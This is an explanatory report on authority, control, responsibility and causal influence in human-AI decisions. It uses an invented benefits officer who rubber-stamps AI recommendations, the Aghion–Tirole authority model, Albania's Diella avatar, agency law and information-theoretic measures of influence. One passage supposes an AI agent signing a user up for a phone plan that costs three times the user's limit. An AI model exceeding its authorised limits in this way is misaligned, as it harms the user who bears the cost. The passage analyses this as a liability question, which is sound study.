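# Control, Authority, Responsibility and Influence in Human-AI Systems

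## Five concepts and one example

Control, authority, responsibility and influence describe ways a person can be connected to a decision that the person and an AI system produce together. People use the words almost interchangeably in everyday speech, so a human's approval of a machine's recommendation can pass for proof that somebody was in control and somebody can take the blame. Five concepts separate these relations. A person has authority if they had the right to decide, causal influence if they changed the outcome, effective control if they could steer it, moral responsibility if they are to blame for it, and accountability if they must answer for it. On any given day, some of these can be true of a person while others are not.

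### A benefits officer and 1,000 files

The following example and its numbers are invented. A public agency pays a benefit to people who qualify for it. An AI system reads each claim and recommends granting or refusing it. No recommendation takes effect until a benefits officer signs it. This required approval is called the sign-off.

One batch holds 1,000 claims. The system recommends refusing 300 and granting 700. The officer must sign all 1,000 decisions, but she has time to examine only 100 files, and she signs the other 900 as recommended. She reverses 16 recommendations in the files she examines, turning 9 refusals into grants and 7 grants into refusals.

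Fifty of the system's 1,000 recommendations were wrong, meaning that correctly applying the benefit's rules to the facts of the claim would have led to the opposite decision. Of the officer's 16 reversals, eight corrected a wrong recommendation and eight overturned a correct one, but she did not know which were which when she signed.

### The five questions

The officer has the right to decide every file in her batch. Authority is the recognised right to make a decision that binds others or takes effect, and it comes from a rule, not from skill. *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008) discusses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example of a police chief who cannot marry people. The chief could say the words as well as anyone, but the law gives them effect only when someone with authority, such as a justice of the peace, says them. Similarly, a colleague may know the benefit rules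 better than the officer does, but the colleague's signature on her batch would have no effect. A justice of the peace who is asleep at home still has authority, but none of the other four concepts applies, because no marriage results, the justice controls nothing, and there is no conduct to blame or explain.

Causal influence is making a difference to an outcome, whether or not anyone intended it or aimed it at a goal. Whether the officer made a difference depends on the comparison. Compared with what the system recommended, she made a difference to 16 claimants, counting the 8 harmful reversals as well as the 8 helpful ones. Compared with a batch that nobody signs, she made a difference to all 1,000, because no decision could take effect without her contribution. That necessity makes her a "human in the loop" as *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the phrase. Influence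 often occurs without the other concepts. If somebody shoves a man from behind and he falls against a stranger and knocks her over, he has made a difference to her, much as a falling object would have, but he had no right to knock her down, could not steer his fall, and has nothing to be ashamed of or to justify.

Control requires more than influence, because an agent can make a difference by accident. Effective control is the ability to steer an outcome reliably toward one's goal across the situations that may arise, including the ability to stop or correct it. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, the human-factors engineers Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) describe control as having enough influence to bring a situation into the state the agent prefers or keep it there. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines being in control as the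 ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A guest standing beside the thermostat in a friend's living room has control of the temperature, because he can feel it, turn the dial and keep the room as warm as he likes. He has this control even though it is not his house, he leaves the dial alone, and nobody will blame him for the cold or ask him to account for it.

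The officer's position is nearly the reverse of the guest's. She could have rejected any recommendation in the 900 files she didn't read, but she had no basis for choosing which ones, so the loop lacked its first part. On the 100 files she read, the loop was complete, but it introduced as many errors as it removed. Her power to reject recommendations is clearly part of control, but how much control it gave her is much less clear.

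Suppose one of the 900 was a sound claim, but the system recommended refusing it and the officer signed. Is she to blame? A person is morally responsible for an action or outcome if they are a fitting target of praise or blame for it. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sets out conditions for this. The person must have been a cause of the outcome, must have been able in practice to choose not to be one, and must have been in a position to foresee the consequences. For blame, they must also have fallen short of a moral duty or a general standard of care. These conditions don't quickly settle the officer's case. She could foresee that the system would be wrong about some of the 900, but not that it would be wrong about this one. Whether she could have chosen otherwise depends on facts about the office, such as whether an officer who declines to sign an unread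 batch keeps her job.

Blame, too, can turn up without the rest. Someone writes a cruel anonymous letter to a neighbour and posts it, and it goes astray in the mail. The writer deserves blame for the act. But the letter changed nothing for the neighbour, the writer could not call it back or guide it to the door, no right to decide anything was in play, and nobody is in a position to demand an explanation. (The writer did of course control the writing. Philosophers disagree about whether blame can ever do without that much.)

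Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European government, which calls the second party a "forum". A forum may be a superior, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Bovens chose the word "consequences" rather than a stricter term such as "penalties" because an ombudsman in many countries cannot punish anyone but still gets wrongs put right. An agency that posts its error rates on a website is transparent, but it is not accountable for them unless a particular body can question it about them.

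A hospital director in her first week may have to explain to inspectors an error made under her predecessor. She had no authority over the hospital then, had no effect on what happened, could not have prevented it and deserves no blame. She must still answer on the hospital's behalf, and the inspectors can act on what she says. The benefits officer is in a similar position if a supervisor or an appeal body can require her to give reasons for any file in the batch. She can give reasons for the decisions on the 100 files she read. For the other 900, she can say only that she signed because she had no time to read them and the system is usually right, which does little to explain to a claimant why the agency refused the claim.

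### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" is troublesome because it could describe the officer in nearly all of these respects. In the 1960s, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart published a story about a ship's captain that shows how many meanings the word has. Deborah Johnson reproduces it in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for the loss of the ship with everyone else aboard. He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligent conduct, a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for many deaths.

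Hart sorted these uses into four senses. The table gives each with its counterpart in the vocabulary above.

| Hart's sense | Meaning | In the captain's story | Term from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role responsibility | The duties that come with a position | The safety of passengers and crew | Duty; the right to decide that may come with it is authority |
| Causal responsibility | Being a cause of what happened | The drinking, or the storms, and the loss of the ship | Causal influence |
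| Liability responsibility | Being open to sanction, in law or in morals | The two court rulings; the moral verdict | Liability in law; moral responsibility for blame |
| Capacity responsibility | Having the mental powers to understand and govern one's conduct | The doctors' opinion | Capacity |

Liability, in this narrower use, is a legal duty to compensate or be punished, and it may exist without fault or control. Johnson's example is a company that must pay for the harm a defective product causes even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. Accountability has no row of its own but fits most closely within Hart's third sense, which Cane (2016), in *Role Responsibility*, divides into attribution, accountability and liability. Cane also argues that the role responsibility of public officials rests on authority and power, not on their mental and physical capacities. This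 fits the benefits officer, whose duty to sign comes with her post.

Effective control is missing from the table. Capacity comes closest, and the two are easy to confuse because both concern what a person is able to do. But capacity is a fact about someone's mind. The officer is sane, sober and competent, so she has capacity for all 1,000 files, including the 900 she knew nothing about. Porter and colleagues leave capacity out of their scheme because the people concerned can be assumed to have it, and most writers on AI do not dwell on it either.

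Only some of these senses of responsibility apply to the software. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can have tasks and be a cause, but cannot have duties, liability or moral responsibility, because it is not a legal person and, in their view, cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. The system is therefore one cause of the 50 wrong recommendations, but any blame for them has to go to people or institutions: the officer, her managers, the agency, the developers.

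"Accountability" is also ambiguous. Bovens complains that it has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and notes that French, German, Spanish and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent that separates it from responsibility. Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for deserving blame, which this report calls moral responsibility. Gardner uses "basic responsibility" for the ability to give an intelligible account of oneself, by way of justification or excuse, even a poor one. This ability is distinct from the obligation to answer, and a person can have it even when there is no forum to answer to.

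### How the distinctions became necessary

According to Gardner, Hart and Feinberg listed the senses of "responsible" because legal and moral writers of the time were sliding from one sense to another within an argument, sometimes without noticing. Improbable claims went unchallenged as a result. Feinberg found ten or eleven senses. Gardner prefers Hart's shorter list, but he thinks both men paid too much attention to blame. Following the philosopher J. R. Lucas, he says that people often ask who is responsible because they want to know why something happened.

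Accident investigators know this difficulty well. Porter and colleagues cite guidance from NHS England, which runs the English health service, advising investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers hear blame in it. Porter and colleagues would keep the word but distinguish cause from blame. In their view, people are to blame for a harm only if they caused it, but causing it is never enough by itself. Investigators who keep this distinction in mind can trace causes without implying blame.

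For engineers, the pressure to distinguish these concepts came from automation. Control had long been a practical question for them. Flemisch and colleagues cite a 1969 rating scale for aircraft handling that is built around whether the aircraft is controllable. With a simple machine, the person who had the duty to operate it was usually also the person whose actions determined what it did. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) describe how the two separate once a system gathers the information, analyses it and proposes the action. The operator may lack the authority to do what the role demands, or may have the authority but find the system too opaque to use it well. An operator may also have full power to override the system but hardly change the likely results, because of how the system and its surroundings behave.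 In each case the law may hold the operator fully responsible. Douer and Meyer wanted to quantify the operator's actual contribution because designers had no way to compare one arrangement with another. Other engineers arrived at the rule that nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority and ability.

Lawyers encounter the same separation after harm has occurred. In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The safety driver behind the wheel had a duty to intervene. Porter and colleagues accept that she was negligent, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. The failures in the car's engineering were also well documented, but prosecutors did not charge the company, so she was the only one to bear criminal liability.

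## Authority and who really decides

The benefits officer had the right to decide all 1,000 claims in her batch, but she signed 900 of them without reading the file. Whether she decided those 900 depends on whether "decide" means having the right to settle a matter or making the choice that prevails. Lawyers and philosophers have analysed the right, and economists have a simple model of whose choice prevails.

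### A power to change rights and duties

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. A lender has a right to repayment because the borrower has a duty to repay. An owner's right to sell her car is different, because it lets her change who has rights over the car by a voluntary act. Hohfeld called this ability a power. He said that anyone whose legal position another person can change in this way has a "liability", by which he did not mean that they owe compensation or face punishment.

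The officer uses this kind of power whenever she signs a decision. If she grants a claim, the agency owes the claimant money, and a refusal ends the claim unless the claimant appeals. Philosophers call this a normative power because using it changes what people owe or may do. Promising is an everyday example, but it binds the person who promises, whereas authority is a normative power to bind others or to settle what they are entitled to.

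Someone can hold a power under bad rules as well as good ones, so holding it does not settle whether anyone ought to accept its use. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that one person normally has legitimate authority over another if the other would act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the first person's directives than by working things out alone. Drivers at a blocked junction all have reason to get through safely, and they will manage it better by obeying a police officer than by each judging the gaps. Raz later added the condition that, on the matter in question, deciding for oneself must not be more important than deciding well.

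An accurate enough AI system could meet Raz's first condition for the officer. On the files she read, she introduced one error for every error she corrected, so with a slightly better system she would do better to follow every recommendation. She would then have a good reason to take the system's advice, but even perfect accuracy would not give the system the power to refuse a claim.

Obedience is also different from authority. Drivers may obey a man in a borrowed uniform who waves them into a side street, even though he has no authority. A lawful order remains lawful even if everybody ignores it. Getting people to obey is a form of causal influence, and a recommendation system has a lot of this influence in an office where staff treat its output as final.

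People can also check how someone came to hold a normative power. In the invented agency, a statute empowers the agency to decide claims, the agency's head assigns that power to a post, and the officer acquires it when she takes the post. Each step can limit the power, for example to one type of benefit or a maximum sum. If she signs a grant outside those limits, a court can treat it as void, however deserving the claimant. The agency can take the power away by moving her to another post, though the decisions she signed while she held it normally stand.

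When a statute gives a person discretion, common-law courts presume that the person must exercise it personally unless the statute allows them to delegate it. A claimant whose file was among the 900 could therefore argue that the officer had no right to delegate the decision to the software, but had done so.

### The Aghion–Tirole model

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, "effective control over decisions". They observe that a company's shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. They use "effective control" in a weaker sense than the one defined earlier. A person has real authority in their sense if that person's choice prevails, whether or not they could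 reliably steer the outcome toward a goal.

The model has a superior (the "principal" in economics) and a subordinate (the "agent"). In the officer's case, she is the superior and the AI system is the subordinate. There are at least three possible projects, and they can carry out at most one. At the start, neither can tell the projects apart. Each project has separate payoffs for the superior and the subordinate, and at least one project would be very bad for the superior and at least one for the subordinate. Doing nothing gives both of them zero.

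The superior has formal authority, and events unfold in this order:

1. Both investigate. The superior puts in enough effort to learn every project's payoffs with probability *E*, and the subordinate does the same with probability *e*. Otherwise they learn nothing.
2. The subordinate, if informed, recommends the project he likes best.
3. The superior chooses. If she is informed, she picks the project that is best for her, whatever he recommended. If she is not, she approves his proposal, because a project picked blindly could be much worse.

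| Who is informed | Probability | What happens | Files in the officer's batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superior | *E* | Her choice prevails | 100 |
| Only the subordinate | (1 − *E*)*e* | She approves his proposal | 900 |
| Neither | (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) | Nothing | 0 |

The officer reads one file in ten, so *E* = 0.1. The system produces a recommendation for every file, so *e* = 1. The system therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. The officer has full formal authority but makes 10% of the real decisions.

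Approving unread proposals can be perfectly sensible. Let *B* be what the superior gains from her own best project, and let α, a number above 0 and up to 1, be the fraction of *B* she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Aghion and Tirole call α a congruence parameter, since it measures how far his favourite also serves her. Her expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her own investigating. She should keep investigating until the cost of a little more effort equals its benefit, which is (1 − α*e*)*B*.

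In the officer's case, a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The system gets 95% of the batch right, so α is 0.95 and the benefit of reading one more file is 0.05. Even an officer who never erred would have to read 20 files, on average, to correct one mistake. If the system were right 99% of the time, she would have to read 100. So as the system improves, a sensible officer has less reason to read the files, and more of the real authority passes to the system.

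The model assumes that an informed superior chooses correctly for her own purposes, since investigation reveals every payoff perfectly. The officer was far less reliable. In the 100 files she read, she corrected eight of the system's 50 errors. If reading had always shown her the right answer, at most 42 wrong decisions would have gone out, but 50 did because she also reversed eight correct decisions. Her 10% measures only how often her judgement prevailed, not the quality of that judgement.

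An uninformed superior does not always have to give in completely. Aghion and Tirole point out that this result depends on how they set up the payoffs. If one of the projects the subordinate might favour would cause her a loss, and he can prove what he knows, she can withhold approval until he shows that his proposal is not that one. An officer could similarly decline to sign any refusal that arrives without supporting evidence. She still would not choose among the options, but she would rule out some of the worst.

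### What shifts real authority to a subordinate

Overload is the factor closest to the officer's situation. A superior with many subordinates finds each extra investigation harder to take on, so she investigates each subordinate less. If the agency doubled the batch to 2,000 claims and the officer still had time for only 100, *E* and her share of the real decisions would both fall to 0.05, even though her formal authority would be unchanged.

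Urgency has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole imagine a product that will become obsolete on a known date, so each day the superior spends checking loses a day's profit. The shorter the product's life, the less carefully she checks, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves without checking. A legal deadline for deciding claims would put the same pressure on the officer.

The abstract also lists "lenient rules", though the paper doesn't discuss them separately. The introduction mentions one obstacle to intervention that would fit, a requirement that several superiors agree unanimously before they overrule anyone. The paper says more about a related practice, in which a superior with many subordinates may build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters, so that they keep taking the initiative on the rest. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this restraint from rubber-stamping,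 as when the officer signs an unread file, because the superior knows she would prefer something else and lets the proposal through anyway.

Adding superiors has a less predictable effect. Suppose the agency requires two officers to sign each file. If each reads a random 10%, the chance that at least one has read a given file is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. But each may read less because the other is also checking. If both drop to 5%, the chance is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, slightly worse than one officer reading 10%. Aghion and Tirole show that this kind of free riding can outweigh the benefit of adding a superior, depending on how quickly checking becomes more burdensome as each superior does more of it. If the superiors want different things, the subordinate may be able to play them off against each other, but their conflict may also make a veto more likely.

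The paper suggests that one way for an outsider to tell who has real authority is to count how often superiors overrule their subordinates. The officer overruled the system in 16 of 1,000 files, or 1.6%, but this understates her share of the real decisions, because she also decided the 84 files she read and left unchanged. The count can also mislead because a subordinate who expects a rejection may never make the proposal. Aghion and Tirole also look to the courts, which have their own tests for who holds real authority, whatever a person's title.

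An agency could go further and drop the sign-off, so that recommendations take effect unless the officer stops or changes them. She would then be a "human on the loop". Aghion and Tirole call this kind of arrangement contingent delegation. The subordinate needs no prior approval, and the superior reverses his decision only when the loss it would cause exceeds the cost of reversing it. If a mistaken payment costs the agency 150 and reversing it costs 200 in staff time, the agency lets the payment stand.

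### Where the comparison with AI fails

Much of the model is about motivation, and that part does not carry over to software. A human subordinate investigates because he hopes to get his way, which could bring him a better career or an easier job. If his superior checks everything, he has less to gain and makes less effort. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a superior has to give up some control to encourage initiative. They also find that the best-run organisation in their model is always overloaded, because a busy superior can make a believable promise not to interfere.

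An agency cannot use this argument to justify giving one officer 1,000 files. The benefits system has no career incentives, and it produces a recommendation for every claim whether the officer reads 100 files or all of them. Reading fewer files saves her time but does not improve the recommendations.

The model also assumes that the subordinate's preferences are his own. An AI system's objective comes from other people, either the developer who chose what to train it on or the managers who decided how to weigh a wrong payment against a wrong refusal. If they tuned the system to avoid overpaying, that preference prevails in all 900 unread files. It is therefore more accurate to say that they hold part of the real authority over those files than that the software holds it. They may work for a supplier, and the model leaves them out because it has only two parties.

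The model also leaves out the claimant, since it counts only the costs and benefits to the superior and the subordinate. An agency that reverses a decision only when its own loss exceeds the cost of reversal may let a wrongful refusal stand because the loss falls on the claimant.

### Diella, a minister without powers

The officer has formal authority and little real authority. Albania's government has tried something like the reverse by giving a minister's title to software. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a cabinet that included Diella, an avatar billed as the world's first virtual minister. Shehu (2026) recounts in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Rama promised public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". Diella began as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal for public services. The National Agency for Information Society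 (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft.

The legal basis for calling Diella a minister is thin. On 12 September 2025, President Bajram Begaj signed the decree appointing Rama. In the English version given by AI World, Article 2 makes Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for how it works. Three days later a second decree named 16 ministers, and Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government* noted that Diella was not among them. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) describes Diella as formally named Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, but the decrees suggest otherwise. In Hohfeld's terms, Article 2 gave Rama a responsibility but gave the software no power. When Diella's avatar addressed parliament on 18 September, Rama gave it the floor, citing the decree and his own speaking time, according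 to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of both decrees. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or in law. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026. In its announcement, reprinted in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court said that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. It then found that it had no ground to review the decrees, because the disputed wording affected only the prime minister and laid down no general rule. It also found that the members of parliament were not a party to any conflict between branches of the state, and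 that there was no constitutional office-holder whose eligibility it could examine.

The full reasoning followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the judges described Diella as a program without legal capacity, used to process data in public procurement. They said it was not a ministry either, because it had no organisation, property or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional. The opposition lost largely because the majority accepted its main point that no such minister exists in law.

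The decrees remain in force, and the title is still in use after the argument about it ended. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reported that Rama was still presenting Diella to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026.

Diella could have real authority without formal authority if procurement officials adopted its output unread, the way the officer signs her 900 files. There is little sign of this so far. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) quotes the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj calling it "just a chatbot", and by February 2026 he still knew of no public evidence that it made decisions autonomously. The government had not explained what data it relied on or how people supervised it. If it did come to influence tenders, it would matter who runs it. Shehu reports that AKSHI oversees the system. Shehu also reports that in December 2025 a special anti-corruption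 court ordered measures including house arrest against senior AKSHI officials, in an investigation reportedly concerned with irregular tenders.

The avatar has also led to a dispute over consent, which is a normative power too. It uses the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha, who says she agreed to their use only for the e-Albania assistant and only for a year. Her lawsuit claims that the government exceeded her consent.

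### What an AI agent agrees to for its user

Private users give an AI agent practical authority when they let it book, buy or negotiate for them. In Hohfeld's analysis, a person who appoints a human agent gives the agent the power to change that person's legal position, for example by signing a contract in that person's name.

Under American common law, software cannot be an agent in this sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of that law, requires the agent to be a person and both sides to consent to the relationship. Its commentary calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, a purchase by an AI agent is the user's own act, carried out with a tool.

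Users cannot avoid a contract just because they never saw it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every US state has adopted, provides that programs acting for the parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed the terms. The act calls such programs "electronic agents", but it does not make them agents in the older legal sense.

Cases are difficult when the software does something its user did not want. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to find a phone plan for at most 20 a month, and it signs up for one at 60. If the law treats the software as a tool, a seller who did not know about the limit can usually hold the user to the deal, because contract law generally goes by how a party's conduct reasonably appears to the other side. The rules for human agents would often lead to the same result. They distinguish actual authority, which is what the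 user permitted, from apparent authority, which is what the user's own words or conduct led the seller reasonably to believe was permitted. A limit the seller does not know about reduces the agent's actual authority but not its apparent authority. Under either approach, the user has a much better chance of getting out of the deal if the seller knew it was a mistake.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what counts as knowing of a mistake when programs do the trading. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, automated trades went through at about 250 times the market price, and the exchange cancelled them. The majority held that the contracts stood. To decide whether the party that gained had known of the other side's mistake, they looked at the state of mind of the programmer who wrote its trading software. That approach suited software that always gave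 the same output for the same input. It is much harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because the developer has never heard of the transaction and the user wrote only a sentence or two of instructions.

A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the seller, the user or both. Software owns nothing and has no legal duties, so when an AI agent exceeds its authority, whoever loses by the deal has to seek compensation from the user, the seller or the developer. Under agency law, a principal who dismisses an agent can remain bound by the agent's later deals with people who reasonably believe that the agent still acts for the principal. If courts extend this rule to software, a user who withdraws an AI agent's permission would also need to tell the businesses it had been dealing with to avoid being bound by its later deals.

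## Causal influence and how to measure it

The benefits officer has full authority over 1,000 claims and makes 10% of the real decisions, in Aghion and Tirole's sense. Her causal influence is the difference she makes to the outcomes, which is separate from both. Researchers have proposed several measures of it. She gets the highest possible score on every file under one measure and about 13% for the batch under another.

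### Gates and switches

The simplest test of influence is whether the decision would have taken effect without the person. Baum and Laux use this test to distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop. They compare the human in the loop to a gate that every decision must pass through, and the human on the loop to a switch that can redirect a process already running.

Baum and Laux argue that the human's causal role differs in kind, not just in degree, between two adjacent levels of an influential scale of automation. At the lower level, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the higher level, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts. If the human falls asleep, the computer carries out its suggestion only at the higher level.

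A required sign-off is a gate, "however routine" it has become, so the officer is necessary even to the 900 decisions she signed without reading. If the agency dropped the requirement and she still read the same 100 files and made the same 16 reversals, every claimant would get the same result. But she would be necessary to only 16 of those results, because the other 984 would have taken effect without her.

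A person acting as a switch who watches closely and leaves a sound decision alone makes no causal difference to that decision. Baum and Laux think the watching still serves a purpose, because the person would have stopped a bad decision. A list of the decisions the person changed would not show this.

Whether someone is a gate also depends on the process. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes. During emergency braking the driver is neither, because the car brakes too fast for anyone to intervene.

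Necessity alone says little about how much anyone contributed. The claimant's application was necessary to each decision, and so was the agency's electricity supply.

### Degrees of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, defines a numerical measure of necessity called the "degree of responsibility". In Hart's terms, it measures only causal responsibility. It leaves out intentions, and a separate "degree of blame" accounts for what the person knew.

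They begin with an election that Mr. B wins against Mr. G by 11 votes to 0. No single voter was necessary, because Mr. B would still have won if any one of them had switched. Yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote helped to cause the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore ask how many other things would have to change before a particular vote became decisive. If the smallest such number is *N*, the voter's degree of responsibility is

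1/(*N* + 1).

In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch, making the count 6–5, before a given voter's switch could change the winner, so each voter scores 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. If the count is already 6–5, no other votes have to change, so each of the six voters on the winning side scores 1. If it is 1001–0, each voter scores 1/501. Anyone who voted for the loser scores 0.

The officer scores 1 on every file, whether or not she read it. For example, if she had withheld her signature from a refusal and everything else had stayed the same, the refusal would not have taken effect, so *N* is 0.

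On each of the 900 unread files, the AI system also scores 1, because the officer would have signed the opposite recommendation too. The two scores add up to 2, so they cannot be shares of a whole. Chockler and Halpern make the same point with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If one rock is enough to break it and both hit at once, each child scores 1/2. If it takes two rocks, each scores 1, because either child could have saved the bottle by not throwing. Required signatures work like the case that takes two rocks, so if an agency required four on every file, all four signers would score 1.

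The score also depends on how one describes the situation. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, stresses that the definition applies only within a causal model, which lists the relevant variables and how each depends on the others. Suppose the agency passes any file the officer declines to sign to a colleague who signs everything. Withholding her signature would no longer prevent a refusal unless the colleague's behaviour also changed, so *N* is 1 and the officer's score falls to 1/2.

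A more detailed model, which records whose signature took effect, could raise it to 1 again. In that model, one could hold fixed the fact that the colleague never signed this file, and the refusal would then depend on the officer alone. Chockler and Halpern discuss the parallel case in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have hit if hers had missed. They suggest it may be unreasonable to suppose that Billy, whose aim is perfect, throws and misses. Halpern regards this dependence on the model as a merit, because it focuses the argument on which model better describes the facts, a question people already argue about in court.

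Even with an agreed model, the measure cannot distinguish the officer from a colleague who reads all 1,000 files or from one who reads none, because all three score 1 on everything they sign.

### The officer's share

Douer and Meyer considered 1/(*N* + 1) but rejected it for their purpose because it applies to a single event whose facts are already known. A designer wants to know how much a person will contribute on average over many uncertain cases. They also objected that humans and machines seldom act as simple substitutes or as equally indispensable partners. Their own measure starts from how well an observer who knows the machine's output could predict the human's choice.

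It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that a result with two possibilities can have. The toss of a two-headed coin has an entropy of 0, because nobody needs to see it land. A decision that goes one way 70% of the time falls in between, at about 0.88 bits. To calculate the entropy, one multiplies each possible result's probability *p* by log₂ *p*, adds up the products and reverses the sign:

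*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*.

Let *X* be the human's choice and *Y* the machine's recommendation. *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the choice before an observer knows the recommendation, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, afterwards. The human's share is

*H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*).

The measure is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the choice and 1 if the recommendation gives no information about it. This version applies where the human makes the final decision, as the officer does. The general version is based on the action finally taken and accounts for everything the machine has sensed and calculated.

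The officer's batch came out as follows.

| Recommendation | She refused | She granted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 291 | 9 | 300 |
| Grant | 7 | 693 | 700 |
| Total | 298 | 702 | 1,000 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. She refused 29.8% of the claims and granted 70.2%. The entropy of that split, *H*(*X*), is about 0.879 bits.
2. She departed from 9 of the 300 recommended refusals, or 3%. The entropy of a split of 3% to 97% is about 0.194. She departed from 7 of the 700 recommended grants, or 1%, which gives about 0.081.
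3. Weighting these by how often each recommendation occurs gives *H*(*X*|*Y*) ≈ 0.3 × 0.194 + 0.7 × 0.081 ≈ 0.115 bits.
4. Her share is 0.115 / 0.879, or about 13%.

This figure is close to her 10% of the real decisions only by coincidence. If she had read her 100 files and agreed with the system on every one, she would still have made 10% of the real decisions, but her share on this measure would be 0. The figure also doesn't depend on whether her reversals improved the outcomes. It would be 13% whether all 16 were corrections or mistakes.

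Douer and Meyer warn that the calculation assumes steady behaviour over the period it covers. But the officer might have read the first 100 files, of which the system had recommended refusing 30, and then signed the other 900 unread. Her share would then be about 69% for the first 100 files and 0 for the rest, which averages to about 7% over the batch. That is roughly half the 13% that comes from pooling all the files. The pooled figure is higher because it is calculated as if nobody knew where in the batch the 16 reversals fell. An observer who knew when she stopped reading would be less uncertain about what she did.

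Measured influence also depends on the mix of cases. *Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2022) proposes an information-based measure of how finely a cause determines its effects, with examples from genetics. It shows that the measure has no definite value until one specifies how often the cause takes each of its possible states. The officer's share has a similar weakness. Suppose next month's system recommends refusing only 50 claims in 1,000, and she again departs from 3% of the recommended refusals and 1% of the recommended grants. Her share rises from 13% to about 27%, though she treats each kind of recommendation as before.

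### Why the two measures disagree

The officer is indispensable but very predictable. Chockler and Halpern's measure compares each decision she signed with what would have happened if she had not signed it. Douer and Meyer's measure depends on how well an observer could guess her decision from the recommendation. A signature that merely repeats the recommendation gets the highest possible score on Chockler and Halpern's measure and the lowest possible score on Douer and Meyer's.

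Because the officer's choice fixes the outcome, the numerator of Douer and Meyer's fraction equals the conditional mutual information. This measures how much more an observer who has seen the recommendation learns about the outcome from her choice. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) point out that this quantity is zero whenever one cause copies another, even if the copy strongly influences the result, because an observer who has seen the original learns nothing more from the copy. The officer's choices on the 900 unread files are copies of this kind.

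Janzing and colleagues think a measure of a causal link's strength should not depend on what produced the cause. In the benefits office, the recommendation reaches the claimant only through the officer's signature, so their conditions make the strength of the link from signature to outcome equal to all the information the two share. This is 0.879 bits, or 100% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

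This limits what a low score can prove, but it doesn't refute Douer and Meyer, who deliberately leave out what the machine could have supplied in order to isolate what the human adds. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) explains a score of 0 as meaning that "the same outcomes would be achieved without human involvement". At this agency nothing takes effect unsigned, so without human involvement there would be no outcomes at all. Their explanation holds only if the agency removes both the officer and the sign-off requirement.

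Their measure does not account for that requirement. In their model, the human's share can be the same whether she is in the loop or on the loop, leaving aside the time she needs to act, because she receives the same information either way. If the agency dropped the sign-off and the officer behaved as before, her share would still be 13%, but she would be necessary to 16 decisions instead of 1,000.

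### How the human share changes with accuracy

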